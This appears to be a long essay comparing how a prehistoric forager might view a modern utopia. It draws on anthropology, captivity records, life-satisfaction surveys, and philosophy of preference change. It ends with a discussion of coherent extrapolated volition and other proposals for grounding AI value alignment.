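*Waist-to-hip ratio, body-mass index, age and number of children* reports that Hadza women typically choose their own husbands and that divorce is common, so a Hadza woman would find neither strange in a utopia. She might be more surprised to find men and women doing the same work. Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues report in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real* that women hunt in some societies, but that every known forager society of recent times divides work by sex.

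How people react to equality will depend partly on what they have to lose. Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, older men had so many wives that hardly any man could marry before he was 30. An old Tiwi man would have good reason to hate a utopia where women chose their husbands, though his unmarried nephew might well love it. Some women might also object to equality. One who had grown up believing that a woman's touch spoils a bow might think it reckless to let women hunt, at least until she saw them succeed.

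### Killing and revenge

Most hunter-gatherers would probably welcome a safer society, but how much safer it would be depends on where they came from. Thomson and Halstead found usable figures for eight peoples who they think resemble the hunter-gatherers of the last ice age. The table sets some of their figures beside the lower of two estimates for today's world in Cold Takes' *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*:

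| Society | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Hadza | 6.6 |
| World today | 7.4 |
| Ju/'hoansi | 42 |
| World in the 20th century, including wars | about 75 |
| Median of the eight hunter-gatherer peoples | 124 |
| Murngin of northern Australia | 330 |
| Median of small-scale farming societies | 595 |

The numbers are very unreliable. The Hadza figure leaves out Hadza whom their neighbours killed. The researcher who studied the Murngin counted 100 war deaths over 20 years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the number. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the violent Hiwi of Venezuela may be a better guide to the Stone Age than more familiar peoples. Thomson and Halstead disagree, because most Hiwi war deaths came from fighting outsiders who were moving onto their land. Karnofsky thinks today's world is safer than the world before farming,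 but says he wouldn't be shocked if today's world turned out to be just as violent once we count large wars and atrocities.

The figures show that hunter-gatherers were not all peaceful, and they make it unlikely that all of them lived in constant war. Most killings had personal motives, especially revenge and quarrels over women. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings among the Ju/'hoansi. Two men committed six of them, and other people then killed both men. Half of the 22 killings were connected in some way to those two men. Nearly everyone else in the area would presumably have welcomed a way to stop them sooner.

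Hunter-gatherers might not have liked the utopia's way of dealing with violence. In a band without police, people often have to settle scores themselves or join with others to kill a dangerous man. Boehm thinks such killings helped keep bands equal. One comparison of 186 societies found that hunter-gatherers were nearly seven times as likely as others to leave redress to the injured person. If someone in the utopia killed a visitor's brother, her hosts would ask her to let strangers deal with the killer, and she might feel that doing so would betray her brother.

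Some evidence suggests that people can give up revenge fairly quickly. Killings declined among the Ju/'hoansi, Inuit, Ache and Andaman Islanders as outside governments gained influence. But in the Andamans, murders reportedly stopped after the British hanged a man for murder. The islanders may have come to prefer peace, or they may just have feared the British.

Hunter-gatherers also had ways to fight without killing anyone, which a utopia could keep. In some societies, opponents held song duels. Among the Netsilik Inuit, two men took turns hitting each other on the forehead or shoulders until one gave up. Ngo would like to direct aggression into sport, and Huxley's islanders give strong, domineering men difficult physical tasks. An Inuit visitor would probably understand both ideas immediately.

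### Spirits and altered minds

Modern utopias have room for religion. Ngo hopes for spiritual experiences and old traditions, and Bostrom's leisured society would promote spirituality. But Ngo describes spiritual experience mainly as a change in a person's state of mind, while for many hunter-gatherers a ceremony is also something people need to do together. The Waramanga of Australia settled disputes with a fire ritual in which opponents and their supporters rushed at each other with flaming torches. In Australia's Western Desert, paths from the sacred stories of the Dreamtime linked neighbouring groups, whose boundaries were unusually open.

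A visitor might therefore be puzzled to see people dance all night because it felt profound, when no one was sick and there was no quarrel to end. She might be horrified that they did nothing for the dead. If she believed that neglected spirits make children ill, the utopia's healthy children could change her mind. Or she might conclude that the spirits didn't live there, and she might want to go home to the ones who knew her.

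Her reaction to altered minds is much harder to guess. People in many societies enter trances or say that spirits possess them, so she might find sharing a mind less strange than a modern office worker would. But possession is temporary, and someone who edits her own desires may never want to change them back.

### How much of a good thing people want

Modern people don't agree about these features either. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose if they could have any amount. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then 6,239 in 27, and in the second survey analysed answers from the 5,650 who had paid attention.

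On a scale from 0 to 100, average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose perfect happiness. The wording may explain some of the difference, because a score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and someone who would want to grieve for her mother could not sensibly choose that.

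The answers about long life are more surprising. If they would age normally, the typical person wanted to live to 90. With a pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120 in the first survey, and just 29% wanted to live for ever. The median with the pill was 500 years in Spain and 100 in Japan:

| Country (second survey) | Ideal lifespan with normal ageing | Ideal lifespan with eternal youth |
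|---|---|---|
| Japan | 85 | 100 |
| Mexico | 85 | 110 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 155 |
| United States | 95 | 250 |
| Spain | 90 | 500 |

Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would want less in cultures strongly influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, because these traditions treat good and bad as connected and always changing. People in those cultures chose levels about six points out of 100 lower for themselves in both surveys, but they wanted about as much for society as a whole as other people did. Religious tradition also can't explain why Mexicans and Spaniards gave such different answers about eternal youth.

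The question about the pill also left open whether anyone else would get one. A person who imagines outliving her husband, her children and everyone who remembers her youth may choose 120 years, but want 500 if they could all live that long too. The woman from 20,000 years ago would surely want to know whether her sister would get the pill as well.

These surveys recruited people through an online research company, so they are not direct evidence about hunter-gatherers. But they do make a hunter-gatherer's refusal harder to interpret. If she turned down the chance to live for three centuries, her hosts might attribute her choice to the values of her band, but most of the survey respondents would probably have turned it down too.

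### The apes and the bananas

In 2015 Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that even the designers of a future can judge it from a description, as the comparison so far has assumed a visitor can. He imagined great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. We do have all the bananas we want, he said, but "there is more to the human condition than that". Carlsmith uses this remark against utopias that are only tidier versions of the present.

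The apes were right about the bananas, but they left out music, jokes and mathematics because they could not conceive of them. A hunter-gatherer's list of things to look forward to, or Ngo's, could also be correct and still omit most of what would be good about a distant future.

This weakens predictions about altered minds more than predictions about children, meat and neighbours. The visitor differs from the designers far less than an ape differs from a human. She could learn their language, hear their music and point out problems in their marriages. As long as the people in the utopia still have human minds, she can understand most of what they offer her.

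The comparison also leaves out the disadvantages, which someone may foresee correctly even if she can't imagine a future's benefits. An ape with some foresight might have asked what humans would do to the forest, and every great ape species other than our own is now in danger of extinction.

An ape who became human and was glad of it would be judging by human standards, so his approval might not persuade the apes who had voted against the change. Carlsmith expects that people who really understood utopia would recognise in it the love and beauty they already knew, but he admits that this may be wrong if human values turn out to be too small for such a future. Before letting anyone alter her mind, the visitor could reasonably ask whether she would still care about her sister afterwards.

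## What people chose when they could compare two ways of life

Some people have lived in two very different societies and then had a chance to choose between them. The most famous are colonists in North America whom Native Americans captured in war and adopted. Since the 18th century, many writers have believed that these captives usually refused to go home.

### Captives who stayed

The best-known account is *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to Peter Collinson*, written in May 1753. Franklin wrote that a Native American child brought up by colonists would leave them for good after one visit to his relatives. He said the same of white people "taken prisoners young" by Native Americans. Their friends ransomed them and treated them with great kindness, but they soon became disgusted with English ways and escaped back to the woods. Franklin had heard of one who came home to a good estate, found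 that it took some trouble to keep, and gave it to his younger brother, keeping only a gun and a coat.

Franklin gave no numbers, and his one example was hearsay. He had been discussing why English labourers worked less when they earned more, and whether poor relief made people lazy. He mentioned the captives because he thought they showed that everyone prefers a life of ease.

In *The White Indians of Colonial America* (1975), the historian James Axtell tried to explain why captives stayed. He found that most of them left no explanation, so he turned to the stories of captives who had returned to the colonies, which supply much of what we know about the attractions of staying.

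The historians Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter complained that Axtell had explained the captives' preference without first checking that it existed. Their 1980 paper *Crossing the Cultural Divide* traced 1,641 cases in which French or Native forces captured New Englanders between 1675 and 1763. Most of the information came from two antiquarians, Alice Baker and Emma Coleman, who had spent decades collecting it. At least 754 of the captives got home, at least 194 died or were killed, and nobody knows what happened to 361. Only 24 certainly stayed with Native Americans for good and another 28 may have, together 3.2% of the total. At least 202 stayed with French Canadians.

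The figure of 3.2% makes Native life look less attractive than it was, because many captives hardly experienced it. Some went home within weeks, and others were soon held by the French instead. Among those known to have spent the last part of their captivity with Native Americans, about 13% stayed or may have stayed, compared with about 45% for the French, leaving out captives in prison. Vaughan and Richter also did not count 38 people who lived willingly with their captors for a time before going home, or 12 who went home only because they were forced to. But even if all 50 had been living with Native Americans, most captives would still not have chosen Native life.

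Age made a great difference:

| Age at capture | Share known to have stayed with the French or Native Americans | Number who stayed, or may have stayed, with Native Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | about 18% | 16 |
| 7–15 | almost 40% | 18 |
| 16 and over | under 4% | 10 |

Girls between 7 and 15 were the most likely to stay, at almost 54%. Eunice Williams was seven when raiders took her from Deerfield, Massachusetts, in 1704. She became a Catholic, forgot her English, married a Native man and died at ninety among the people who had adopted her.

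Williams could not compare adult life in the two societies, because she knew English life only as a small child. Adult captives knew English life well, but many spent too little time with Native Americans to know Native life. These captives had also grown up with stories of Native cruelty, and their ministers had told them that God would punish anyone who took up Native ways.

The captors also did some of the choosing. They often raided to replace relatives who had died, and they might give an adopted captive a dead person's name and place in the family. Vaughan and Richter think the captors probably kept the few captives who met their standards and exchanged most of the others for money. Captors hid their favourites when envoys came to collect prisoners. The captives who stayed were therefore partly those their new families most wanted, and they had a mother and brothers from the day they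 were adopted. The woman from 20,000 years ago might also settle into a utopia much more easily if a family there wanted her.

The Iroquois and many of their neighbours grew maize, so most of these captives were choosing between two farming societies rather than between farming and a hunter-gatherer life. One of the two societies had more hunting, more freedom and fewer possessions.

Vaughan and Richter also doubt that Native Americans almost never chose English life. They think New England's colonists probably won more converts than its Native peoples did, although the colonists treated newcomers much worse. Native converts had to give up nearly everything about their past and still were not accepted. In 1767 David Crosby wrote to Eleazar Wheelock, who worked among Native Americans, that some prominent residents of Middletown, Connecticut, said they could never respect a Native American,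 Christian or not, enough to eat at the same table. A Native student who went home might have liked English books and houses but disliked how the English treated him.

### The argument over "almost invariably"

David Graeber and David Wengrow made these cases famous again in *The Dawn of Everything*, which stresses how varied early societies were. In its first chapter, *Farewell to Humanity’s Childhood*, they write that the only dependable way to find out which of two ways of life is better is to watch what people choose after fully experiencing both.

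Graeber and Wengrow claim that settlers who could choose between Indigenous and European society "almost invariably" stayed with Indigenous societies, and that Indigenous people who had joined European society almost invariably left it. Some captives said they liked the freedom, including freedom from constant work. Others liked living where nobody was allowed to become destitute. They say the most common reason was the strength of the bonds between people.

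Their main example is Helena Valero, whom the Yanomami of the Amazon abducted in 1932. She lived with them for more than twenty years, married twice and gained some importance. In 1956 she left to look for her family, but she was lonely and sometimes hungry, and she eventually returned to the Yanomami. Valero tried both lives as an adult, which makes her a better witness than Eunice Williams. But she compared a respected position among the Yanomami with poverty in Brazil, and she might have chosen differently if she had been rich there. The Yanomami also live largely on plantains and cassava that they grow, so they are not purely hunter-gatherers.

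The historian Daniel Immerwahr, who reviewed the book in *The Nation*, called the claim about captives "ballistically false". He pointed out that the only scholarly authority Graeber and Wengrow cite for it is a dissertation, *The Assimilation of Captives on the American Frontier* (Heard 1977), in which Heard argues the opposite. Heard concludes that people of all races reacted to captivity in much the same way. Young children generally took to their new society and older captives generally didn't.

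The count of New England captives supports Immerwahr, at least for that region. It is also consistent with Heard's view that few adults stayed, though children under seven stayed less often than older children. Graeber and Wengrow's test is still sensible, but hardly anyone in the colonial records met its conditions, which are knowing both societies well as an adult and being equally free to live in either.

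### Hunter-gatherers who met states and markets

Whole peoples have also had to decide how to respond to settled life. *Scramble and Cling*, a post on the blog Do the Math, argues that if life outside modern society were miserable, people living that way would have rushed towards European ships, but instead they fled or shot arrows.

Their resistance suggests that they had something worth defending, but it does not show that they rejected settled life itself. People also defend poor and unhappy countries against invaders, and the newcomers brought guns, disease and claims to the land. To learn what people thought of settled life, we need cases in which they still had land to live from, nobody punished them for refusing, and they could go back if they changed their minds.

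One of the closest cases comes from Australia, where in 1984 a family of nine Pintupi people met some relatives from a settlement. The family had been living as hunter-gatherers in the Gibson Desert without contact with the outside world. The relatives told them that the settlement had plenty of food and that water came out of pipes. Nobody forced the family to move there, but they did, and all of them stayed except one young man, who went back to the desert about two years later. However, they may have moved as much for company as for the food and water, because nearly all the other Pintupi had left the desert long before and the young people would have had trouble finding anyone to marry there.

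In 1997 and 2002, Botswana's government moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve and into settlements with clinics and schools. In 2002 it also cut off their water supply. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the removals were unlawful. Some families then went back, even though the government still refused to reopen their borehole. Others stayed in the settlements. Their staying after the ruling is better evidence that they preferred modern services than their living there before it, because the government had moved them there.

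The Tanzanian government tried to settle the Hadza in the mid-1960s, and many of them soon returned to the bush. Today a fair number of Hadza move towards settled life every year, but farmers and herders have taken much of their land. Families who leave a camp because there is less game do not necessarily prefer settled life.

Some peoples have given up farming. In the 18th century many Cheyenne lived in villages on the northern Plains of North America and grew maize. After they got horses, they left their fields to follow the bison, though enemies with guns were also pushing them west. Not Even Past's *A False Dawn*, a review of Graeber and Wengrow's book, agrees with them that people might avoid farming because they did not want to be ruled. It also cites reports from Inner Asia of camps where women, children and war captives sometimes tilled a few fields. So when a people is said to have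 rejected farming, it may be that only the men did, because they could leave the work to others.

The clearest refusal in the colonial records is of an English education. In Franklin's account of a treaty meeting, English commissioners offered to educate half a dozen young men of the Six Nations, the Iroquois confederacy. The Iroquois answered that some of their youths had already been to the college and had come back useless, unable to kill a deer or surprise an enemy. They politely offered to educate a dozen or two English children instead. They judged the college by the skills a young man needed at home.

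People have been much readier to accept another society's goods than its way of life. The Native peoples of New England took muskets and European clothes while resisting the missionaries, and the colonists learned Native ways of travelling and fighting. Vaughan and Richter think that nearly everyone in the region took what they wanted from the other side and kept most of their own culture. The woman from 20,000 years ago would probably soon want a steel knife, but her hosts should not take that as a sign that she wants to live among the people who made it.

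### High satisfaction with little money

People who have never compared two ways of life can still say how they feel about their own. For the 2024 paper *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with incomes close to zero*, the earth scientist Eric Galbraith and his colleagues surveyed 2,966 people from Indigenous and other local communities at 19 sites around the world. Only 64% of the households had any cash income.

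People with almost no money rated their satisfaction with their lives at 6.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The lowest site average was 5.1, and four sites averaged above 8, which is at least as high as the Scandinavian countries usually score in global polls. These ratings are surprisingly high, because richer countries tend to be more satisfied in those polls.

Their answers are hard to compare with those of Danes or Finns. Suppose two women have equally good lives, but one thinks it rude to boast and rates hers a 6, while the other wants to please the interviewer and rates hers a 9. Researchers could check for this by asking both women to rate the same imaginary life, such as a healthy widow's with two goats and three grown children. If the first woman gives the widow a 4 and the second gives her a 7, they are probably just using the scale differently. The word used for "satisfied"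 may also be closer to "at peace" in one language and "successful" in another.

People who hated village life may have moved to a city before the researchers arrived, which would raise the average among those who stayed. Many of the communities farm, herd or fish, so the survey isn't mainly about hunter-gatherers.

Even with these problems, the survey makes it hard to argue that people need high incomes to be satisfied with their lives, but it doesn't show that they would refuse them. A mother who rates her life an 8 may still walk two days to get her son to a doctor. The woman from 20,000 years ago might also have rated her life an 8, and her hosts would be wrong to assume that she had wanted to be rescued from it.

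### What her later contentment would prove

Suppose the woman moves to the utopia and after ten years says that she loves it. Her hosts might think this settles which life is better, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill seems to support them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who knows both well, as long as they don't prefer it just because they feel they ought to. He extended the idea to whole ways of living, and trusted Socrates over a pig about which of them has the better life because only Socrates knows both sides.

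By this test, the woman is a much better judge than her hosts, who have never lived in a camp. But Mill wanted nearly all the qualified judges to agree, so he would need to hear from many people like her. He also had to explain why some people who know the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He said the capacity for higher pleasures is delicate and is easily lost if people don't use it.

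That is sometimes true, but it lets anyone dismiss a choice they dislike. If the woman went home, her hosts could say she had never learned to enjoy their music, and if she stayed, her sister could say soft beds had left her unable to enjoy a hunt. We would need independent evidence that she had lost a capacity, such as her no longer being able to follow a story she used to love.

The political theorist Jon Elster raises a different doubt in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox has unknowingly adjusted his wants to what he can get. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less doesn't have an adaptive preference in this sense, because she chose the change.

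If the woman cannot go home, she may gradually persuade herself that the camp was colder and her relatives more quarrelsome than they were. Some New England captives may have gone through something similar. Their French hosts sometimes encouraged them to suspect that their families were dead, which would have made it easier to stop wanting to return. But the woman's wants may also have adapted to her circumstances before she left. In a camp where nobody lives for centuries, she might say that a long life would be tedious, perhaps because she couldn't have one. We therefore can't assume that her original preferences were her real ones and the later ones false.

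Elster thinks a want is less suspect if the person was free to do otherwise. If the woman could have gone home at any time in the past ten years and has visited her sister every summer, she has much less reason to deceive herself about either place, so her contentment would count for more.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examines choices like the woman's from the position of someone who has not yet decided. These choices involve experiences that people cannot imagine properly until they have them, and that also change what they care about. Her main real example is becoming a parent, and her most memorable imaginary one is becoming a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but their preferences changed when they became vampires. Someone deciding whether to join them does not know what it would be like, and she can't simply consult her current preferences,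 because they would soon change too.

Moving to a utopia could be like this. If the woman will stop caring about hunting and start caring about mathematics, should she decide by the values she has now or by the ones she will have later? Paul suggests that people can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A curious young man with no children may want to find out, but a woman whose sister depends on her has more to lose and might reasonably say she doesn't.

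As with Bostrom's apes, this is a much bigger problem when she is offered changes to her mind than when she is offered medicine, because she already knows what it is like to bury a child.

On OUPblog, the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the term "hedonic normalization" for the process by which people come to find their surroundings normal, including the technology they grow up with, whether they live in the Arctic or the Kalahari. A car would seem miraculous to an ancient Roman, is boring to a New Yorker, and will seem dirty and primitive to someone in 23rd-century Cairo. We would be miserable living in Pompeii, with its streets full of dung and rotting vegetables, but the Pompeians were much less miserable there.

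One reader asked why people would bother to improve conditions they found normal. Agar replied that the Pompeians would have liked cleaner streets, but that the dirt did not depress them as it would us. He accepts that technology makes life better but thinks we exaggerate how much.

The woman is the kind of time traveller Agar warns about. Her delight at hot water would be poor evidence of how happy it makes her hosts, and their horror at her old camp would be poor evidence of how she felt there. Her delight might also fade. If she still loves the utopia after ten years, when hot water has become boring, that is better evidence that it suits her than anything she says in the first month. Agar's examples are about dirt and machines, though, and people may not get used to everything. Children often died in her band, but it would be rash to conclude that their mothers hardly minded.

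### Whether the utopia suited her or changed her

After ten years, the woman loves the utopia, perhaps because it gave her what she had always valued, or perhaps because living there replaced her values with those of its designers. She would probably sound equally sincere in both cases, so we can't find out which is true by asking her whether she is happy.

A record of what the newcomer thought when she arrived would help. Suppose she said then that people should never let an old man eat alone. If she still thinks so, and loves the utopia partly because its old people have company, the utopia suits a value she brought with her. If she now sees nothing wrong with letting him eat alone, her view has changed, and we would want to know why. She may have learned that many old people there enjoy a quiet dinner and can have company whenever they like. She could explain that to her sister, who has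 never lived in the utopia, and her sister might come to agree. If she can say only that people there don't worry about such things, she has probably just absorbed her neighbours' standards.

This test isn't perfect, because her sister may not understand why something is good. Someone who has never heard an orchestra might not see why anyone would sit still for two hours to listen to one. The Iroquois who complained about the college could fairly say that it had ruined their young men as hunters, but they were in no position to judge whether the Latin taught there was worth learning.

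Elster offers another test, which is to reverse the move. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If they move back and soon prefer the country again, they were only adapting to wherever they lived. If they have learned something about the two places, their new preference should last. The woman in the utopia could spend a year in her old camp, with her sister and her old friends, and then say where she wants to live. But a preference for the utopia could also last because living there had permanently changed her values. Eunice Williams, for example, did not become a Puritan again when she visited her relatives in New England as an adult.

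The most informative test would send half of the woman's band to a utopia where neighbours eat together every night, and half to an equally rich and comfortable one where everyone eats alone. People would be assigned at random, and after ten years anyone could move to the other place or go home. If both halves are equally content and each finds the other's customs strange, then people come to love wherever they end up, and their love is little evidence that the place suited them. If most of those who eat alone leave as soon as they can, while the others stay, then the values they brought with them still guide their choices.

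The colonial wars amounted to a crude version of this experiment on children. Children from the same Puritan towns grew up to be French Catholics or members of Native families, depending largely on who kept them, and many stayed for life in either society. It is hard to believe that each child happened to land where the values suited him or her already, so their new homes must have formed most of their values. Adults were much harder to change, or at least had less time to change, and fewer than one in 25 stayed in either society. If the woman's surviving children come to love the utopia, that would therefore be weak evidence in its favor, since they might have loved almost any place that treated them kindly. It would be stronger evidence if she came to love it, especially if she had gone back to see her sister and then returned.

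## Designing a future that people with different values would endorse

People who grow up in a place tend to love it, so designers can't find out whether a utopia is good just by asking its inhabitants. They have to decide beforehand whose values to build on. They could work out what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, or build on the desires that evolution gave everyone. Both strategies work only if people's values are alike at some level. Designers who doubt this could instead build a world in which people live in different ways and can change their minds.

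### What everyone would want on reflection

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should work out humanity's extrapolated values and act on them. He thought its programmers had no right to write their own morality into it, and would get some of it wrong if they tried.

He explains the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what Fred said without helping him. Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to design one, but he already has wishes that bear on the design. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

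The AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were better people by their own standards, and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, the AI should not count his wish for Steve's death. The prediction includes growing up together because people change one another's minds.

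The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Strong wishes would count for more than weak ones, so a minority could outweigh a majority. If 60 people in 100 want something with a strength of 1 and 10 people oppose it with a strength of 8, the opponents win by 80 to 60. Yudkowsky would also make it easier for the AI to prevent things than to start them, especially when people today could not understand the reasons. If our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes now, but not making everyone eat them.

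The woman from 20,000 years ago would agree to a children's hospital as soon as someone explained it. She might need years of argument to agree that her daughter could refuse a husband. She might never understand why anyone would merge two minds, so the AI should be very slow to push her towards it.

In fact the AI would not consult her. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, counts only living people, including uncontacted tribes. It leaves out the dead partly because they cannot object, though the living might decide on reflection to include them. One reader replied that someone could just as well argue for giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived. By the Population Reference Bureau's rough estimate, 117 billion people have been born, so under that rule the living would have about 7% of the votes. People from farming societies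 would have a large majority and, at least before any extrapolation, might favor monarchy.

### Whether Archimedes would agree with us

In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, LessWrong user cousin_it says that one justification for CEV was that an AI should get similar results whether it starts from Archimedes or from a 21st-century American. The 2004 CEV paper doesn't make this claim or mention Archimedes.

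In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes built a lasting artificial mind with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which they think could have been a great tragedy. They then ask how an AI programmed by Archimedes could recognise some of our ethics as progress "as opposed to mere moral instability". They pose this as an open problem and don't predict that his AI would agree with our ethics. Yudkowsky explores the same problem in *Archimedes’s Chronophone*, where a device for talking to Archimedes garbles any advice too far ahead of his time. If someone tells him that women should vote, he hears that Syracuse should install a virtuous tyrant.

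Still, the proposal needs something close to the claim to be true. If people from different centuries would disagree however long they reflected, the future would depend on when someone happened to build the AI. Yudkowsky admits that humanity may not want anything in the required sense, in which case the AI should fail safely. But he hoped for agreement, because learning settles disputes about facts and because love adds up across people while hatred cancels out. People on two sides of a war want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone and so wanted much the same. These two examples favor the argument, because most people love their own children far more than a stranger's, and two parents would want opposite things if there were only enough medicine for one child.

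Cousin_it objected that the Archimedes claim assumes values have mostly improved since his time, rather than drifted. Our values look good by our own standards, but we would think the same of any values we had ended up with. *Value evolution* likewise traces the proposal's appeal to a belief that morality has improved because people got smarter. Karnofsky, in *“Moral progress” vs. the simple passage of time*, reports a similar complaint from readers, who asked why they should care how future people will judge them if those people will simply have different views.

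One reply to cousin_it was that people use many of the same mental processes to answer moral and factual questions. Our factual answers have improved enormously, so those processes must have improved, and our moral answers probably have too. The argument has some force, but Nazi Germany had excellent scientists in 1940, so being good at factual questions doesn't guarantee good moral answers. The argument also depends on the assumption that reasoning caused most moral change, which is hard to establish when historians disagree even about how likely the abolition of slavery was.

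The same commenter suggested discarding any value that survives only through historical accident and habit. Another replied that a man may know he would worship a different god if someone had swapped him at birth, and still worship his own just as much. The rule would also count against loving one's family. The woman has this particular sister by accident, but that is no reason to stop loving her.

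The most direct reply was that Archimedes would very likely reach the same answer as a modern person if he lived for a thousand years with the rest of humanity, thought a billion times faster and learned everything the AI knew. A sceptic asked why the starting point mattered if Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee would all reach the same answer. Why not just write the answer down? Someone replied that the chimpanzee wouldn't reach it, because the result depends on what human minds share.

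But if Archimedes spends his thousand years among modern people, he may come to agree with them the way captured New England children came to agree with their captors. To show that reflection changed his mind, we would have to let some copies of him reflect among modern people and others among ancient Greeks, and see whether the two groups still agreed.

It would also be hard to check the AI's answer. One commenter imagined the AI announcing that humans would, after enough thought, want to walk around with watermelons on their feet. This could be a profound discovery about ourselves or a bug in the program. Yudkowsky considered letting one broad-minded person look at the planned future and answer yes or no. This judge could not simply reject whatever disgusted him, because even a good future would contain something that horrified people today. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that most American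 abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

### The extrapolated Romans

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI researcher Nate Soares takes a stronger position than the 2004 paper. He thinks the first people to control a very powerful AI must avoid value lock-in, which happens when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. To show why, he asks us to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. He says it shouldn't matter who these first people are if they do the job properly. He guesses that an AI would do much the same whether it extrapolated his own values or everyone's.

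One reader asked why a Roman with Roman values would not consider locking them in a great success. Another replied that the Roman would not keep those values if he reflected on them, so locking them in would be like a five-year-old committing for life to the career he wants today. The second reader would happily lock in extrapolated Roman values, which he expected to differ little from anyone else's.

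His opponent pointed out that values can change over history for reasons other than reflection. If one country conquers another, the grandchildren of the conquered may share the conquerors' values, but this is no evidence of what their grandparents would have concluded by thinking. The opponent expected people from different periods to have quite different extrapolated values. Someone else thought these values would differ even among people alive today, and was confident that his own would differ from his wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's.

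Whether an AI would build the same future for a Roman and a modern person depends on how much of each person it considers. If it looks only at what all human minds have in common and builds a good future for that kind of mind, the result will be the same for both, because it has ignored their differences. If it starts from the particular things each of them values, it will probably build different futures. The AI can therefore get more agreement by ignoring more of each person, but if it ignores enough, it will build a future that no actual Roman asked for.

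Another critic said there is no neutral way to extrapolate even one person's values. People could settle on different values depending on where they started and what they heard first, and whoever chooses the procedure influences the result. A defender of Soares expected people to converge on whether slavery is wrong, but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, which they can decide for themselves. That seems reasonable for those two examples, but many disagreements between a hunter-gatherer and her hosts would fall somewhere between them, such as whether to avenge a brother and whether it is acceptable to leave the dead without a ceremony.

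*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes the proposal for relying on strong assumptions about convergence. Yudkowsky answers, in a remark quoted in the post *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the AI should act only where a person's extrapolated wishes cohere. Where they could settle in several ways, it should keep acceptable options open. If people agree about very little, though, the AI will prevent only a few disasters and leave most of the utopia for others to design.

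### Building on evolved human nature

Roger Dearnaley thinks Yudkowsky's procedure is too vague for humanity to stake its survival on. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he proposes that AI systems should treat human values as a subject for biology. He defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. His examples of things people value include flowers, seashores, honesty, freedom within certain limits and temperatures of about 24°C. A man may want all the money in every bank in town, but his neighbours will stop him because people have also evolved a sense of fairness.

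These motives don't rank every possible future. Nearly everyone would rank a future in which an AI kills all humans below one in which people live in small bands or in cities. But evolved motives may not determine whether bands or cities are better. Mathematicians call this kind of incomplete ranking a partial order. Where the ranking is incomplete, Dearnaley leaves the choice to societies, for example between individual freedom and group unity. He concludes that an AI should above all prevent extinction and avoid other choices that people might regret and could not undo.

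This strategy should suit the woman from 20,000 years ago, because she would have these motives as fully as the designers do. It works even if customs and judgements change, as long as inherited motives are stable, and ancient DNA gives no sign that people's basic motives have been replaced. However, Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is plausible stories that are hard to test. Researchers still disagree about whether humans evolved mainly in small bands of equals, so an AI might design the utopia around the wrong picture of how early humans lived.

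Evolved desires can also harm people in new surroundings. A love of sugar helped people when sugar was rare, but now it can lead to diabetes. Dearnaley would let people do as they like when little is at stake. When a lot is at stake and there is no easy fix, he wants the AI to discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is the standard in Yudkowsky's procedure. A utopia would be new in almost every way, so designers might need this exception most of the time.

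A more troubling objection is that evolution gave people motives that many of us reject. One reader told Dearnaley that evolved values favour "my tribe", and that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley proposes that people evolved to treat members of their own society fairly, and that in a world connected by trade this society includes everyone. But people have always fought about who belongs. The woman might readily agree that her group should share its meat fairly, but be astonished to hear that the group includes eight billion people.

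Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why some philosophers distrust evolved values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it gave our ancestors values that helped them leave descendants, whether or not those values were right. Philosophers have used such arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution and favoring our own species.

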